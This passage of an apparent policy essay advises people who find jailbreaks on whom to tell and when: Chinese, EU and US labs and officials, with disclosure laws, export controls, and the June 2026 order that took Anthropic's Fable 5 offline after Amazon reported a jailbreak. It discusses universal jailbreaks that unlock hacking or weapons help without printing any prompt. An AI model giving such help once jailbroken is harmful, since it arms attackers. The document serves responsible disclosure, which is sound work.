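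For phishing, the finder can instead send the full prompt to the Chinese lab at about the same time as the frontier labs, because all five models in the example can write a convincing email and the Chinese state doesn't need a jailbreak to get one. This applies only if tests show that the prompt doesn't also unlock more dangerous help from the American models. A universal jailbreak often does, because it works for many kinds of request. In that case the finder could first send the Chinese lab a warning without the prompt, so that it can assign staff and name a secure contact.

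### Microsoft's limits on early warnings

In July 2025, around the time of the suspected SharePoint leak, Microsoft stopped giving Chinese security companies the same early information as other members of its warning programme. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the new limits apply in countries where companies must report vulnerabilities to their government (*Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws*, 2025). According to Windows Central, the affected companies no longer get code that demonstrates a flaw, only a general written description when Microsoft releases the patch.

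The finder of a jailbreak can use Microsoft's criterion, since it depends on the recipient's legal duties instead of its nationality. Microsoft's timing is harder to copy because when a Chinese security company hears late about a Windows flaw, customers can already install a patch. A Chinese AI lab has to build its own defence, so a general description on publication day could leave its users exposed for weeks. A better compromise would be to send the lab the full prompt a week or two before publication, once the most capable models can block it.

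### European and other non-US developers

Finders have already shared cross-model jailbreaks with developers in allied countries, as Microsoft did with Mistral and Cohere.

The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay, but a private report of a working jailbreak would rarely trigger that duty by itself. A serious incident is one that leads to harm such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A prompt that could help someone cause such harm isn't an incident until the harm happens.

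The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets shorter deadlines. Since September 11, 2026, makers of software products sold in the EU have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Both go to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. As in China, it is unclear how far the law covers jailbreaks. A downloadable model fits its definition of a product more easily than a hosted chatbot does.

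The finder's wording could therefore matter. "This prompt works on your model" describes a weakness, but "criminals are using this prompt on your customers' systems" might start the 24-hour clock. The finder should still tell the company about any attacks, and the message should separate what the finder saw from what the finder suspects.

These laws also apply to American companies that sell in the EU, so leaving Mistral off the list wouldn't keep a report away from European officials. There is little reason to treat a European lab differently from an American one with a similar model.

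US officials may still object to sharing sensitive information with companies in allied countries. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the US government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, that would receive access to its Mythos model. Officials approved the list, but Anthropic later added about 50 more names. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. This damaged trust before Fable 5 was released. The dispute concerned access to a model, but a lab that plans to send dangerous prompts to foreign companies could face similar objections.

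### What a US finder may send abroad

US export rules don't generally stop a finder from warning a foreign developer. The Commerce Department's controls on hacking tools exempt "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, so that they can resolve it. A jailbreak prompt probably isn't a hacking tool under those rules anyway.

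Companies on the department's Entity List are a harder case, because Americans need a licence to send them most items and technical information covered by the export rules. The department added the Chinese AI developer Zhipu to the list in January 2025. After it listed Huawei in 2019, it issued a temporary licence that specifically allowed people to tell the company about security flaws in its products. That suggests officials thought such reports might otherwise be illegal. The export rules don't cover information that is already public, so a finder can point a listed company to the published account. A finder would need legal advice before sending the company an unpublished prompt.

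Sanctions can be stricter. The US Treasury bars Americans from providing services to people and companies on its blocked list, and helping a listed developer fix its model might count as a service. Both lists change, so the finder should check them just before sending anything.

These controls can also reduce the number of warnings from abroad. Cary and Del Rosso cite earlier research that found some Chinese companies reported far fewer software flaws after the United States put them on the Entity List.

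The June 2026 order against Anthropic restricted access to its models but did not restrict reports about them. A finder without US citizenship would still have been unable to test a fix on Fable 5, even from an office in California. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

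### How US officials learned about the Fable 5 jailbreak

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak Amazon's researchers had found, so Anthropic got a private warning from a fellow member of the Frontier Model Forum. But if Amazon found the technique after the launch, Anthropic had the report for at most two days before officials heard about it.

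On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call scheduled on another topic. The officials suggested raising it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day, and also expressed concern about the hacking abilities of other companies' frontier models.

This is the most detailed account, but it relies on two people familiar with Amazon, which had good reason to present the disclosure as almost accidental. Other reports differ. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. The Miami Herald's account,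 in which Amazon engineers took the report to the Commerce Department on June 12, may describe a later step.

The reports broadly agree that Amazon told senior officials on June 11. They don't establish whether Amazon volunteered the information or how much the other companies' calls mattered.

At 1 p.m. on Friday, according to Axios's source at Anthropic, the US government gave the company 90 minutes to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

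### The government's reasons and its critics

White House adviser David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order after Amodei refused. Other officials described the order as a last resort after hours of talks. One told Axios that no other company's model reached the standard set by Mythos, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 was more serious than one of any other model on the market.

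Officials may have had another reason. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. If that was true, waiting for a fix could have been dangerous. But Semafor couldn't establish what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. An official told Axios that talks had begun early on Friday, while the company's source said the 90 minutes began with the 1 p.m. call. On either account, Anthropic had less than a day, far too little time to build a new classifier, so telling it to fix or withdraw the model immediately amounted to telling it to withdraw the model.

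Security specialists objected that the jailbreak was minor. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and thought the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders need AI to answer. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised an open letter against the restrictions. Nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, thought the results weren't unique to Anthropic's models.

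Anthropic's tests of weaker models support these objections. Even Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, could write the only exploit demonstration in the report. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result, and it had also shown Moussouris the report. Still, the tests covered models from three developers, and outsiders could repeat them.

The critics have a stronger case about this jailbreak than about the general policy. Officials had reason to worry about a model with Mythos's abilities, and on June 12 they couldn't know whether Amazon had found the worst technique available. A short pause while government specialists tested it would have been defensible. But officials knew that Anthropic disputed the danger, and they restricted hundreds of millions of users indefinitely without giving the company written evidence.

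Politics may also have influenced the decision. Earlier in 2026 the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied any connection. The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the legal authorities behind the order were never designed for AI models that people use over the internet.

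On June 26, the government began to relax the restrictions by letting selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the talks had produced "significant progress". The controls on both models ended on June 30, after government researchers had reviewed Anthropic's safeguards, including the new classifier.

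The order itself disrupted useful work. The trusted partners using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their own software lost access to it for at least two weeks. So did Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might otherwise have helped test a fix. British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had also been using Fable 5. None of them had any say in whether the US government should hear about the jailbreak first.

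### When a warning reaches a government anyway

After the controls ended, Anthropic promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and notify the appropriate parts of the US government. It will also share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them. A finder who reports a significant jailbreak to Anthropic should now expect US officials to hear about it, even if the finder never contacts them.

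| Recipient | What may lead it to tell a government | Deadline | Would a jailbreak count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| company in China | a vulnerability in its product | two days | unclear |
| company selling software in the EU | learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw | 24 hours for the first warning | unclear |
| developer of one of the most powerful models sold in the EU | a serious incident | without undue delay | only if it leads to serious harm |
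| Anthropic | its own promise to the US government | no fixed time | yes, if significant |

Unlike the Chinese rules, Anthropic's promise is voluntary and lets the company decide which jailbreaks are significant. The US government also has a process for deciding whether to keep a software flaw secret for its own use. That process generally favours telling the developer, according to Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*. But American intelligence agencies hack foreign systems too, and a finder outside the United States may not consider them safer recipients than Chinese agencies.

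Unlike a lab, a government can warn power companies and hospitals, investigate people who are already using the jailbreak, and test the prompt on models from every developer. The finder should therefore contact a government early if an attack is under way, or if the jailbreak gives reliable help with a biological weapon. In less urgent cases, the finder should tell the developer first and give it a few days to check the report.

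It also matters which officials receive the report. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has staff who test AI models, and it later examined Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's warning instead went from a chief executive to the Treasury Secretary. A planned government clearinghouse for vulnerabilities would probably also sort jailbreak reports, though Axios reports doubts that the administration still has enough cybersecurity staff to do this well.

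The report should include the success rate, the harm in question, the results on other companies' models, and when the developer expects to have a fix, whichever office it goes to. Including these details may not prevent a hasty decision. Anthropic told officials on June 12 that other models could do the same thing, but the officials weren't persuaded. An independent tester might have been more convincing than a company defending its own product.

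Officials should also ask who benefits from a report. Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors but also developed competing models, and Axios did not name the other companies that called. If one call can take a rival's best product off the market, companies have an incentive to exaggerate. A lab that discovers a jailbreak in its own model has an incentive to downplay it. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the Fable 5 order could make labs less open with the government.

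Suppose the jailbreak in the invented example gives dangerous hacking help only on the two frontier models. The finder should send both labs the full prompt, ask whether and when they will tell the US government, and offer CAISI the same evidence after the labs have had a few days to confirm it. The finder can send the Chinese lab the prompt once both frontier labs block it, about a week before publication. If attackers are already using the jailbreak, the finder should tell the two labs and the government on the same day.
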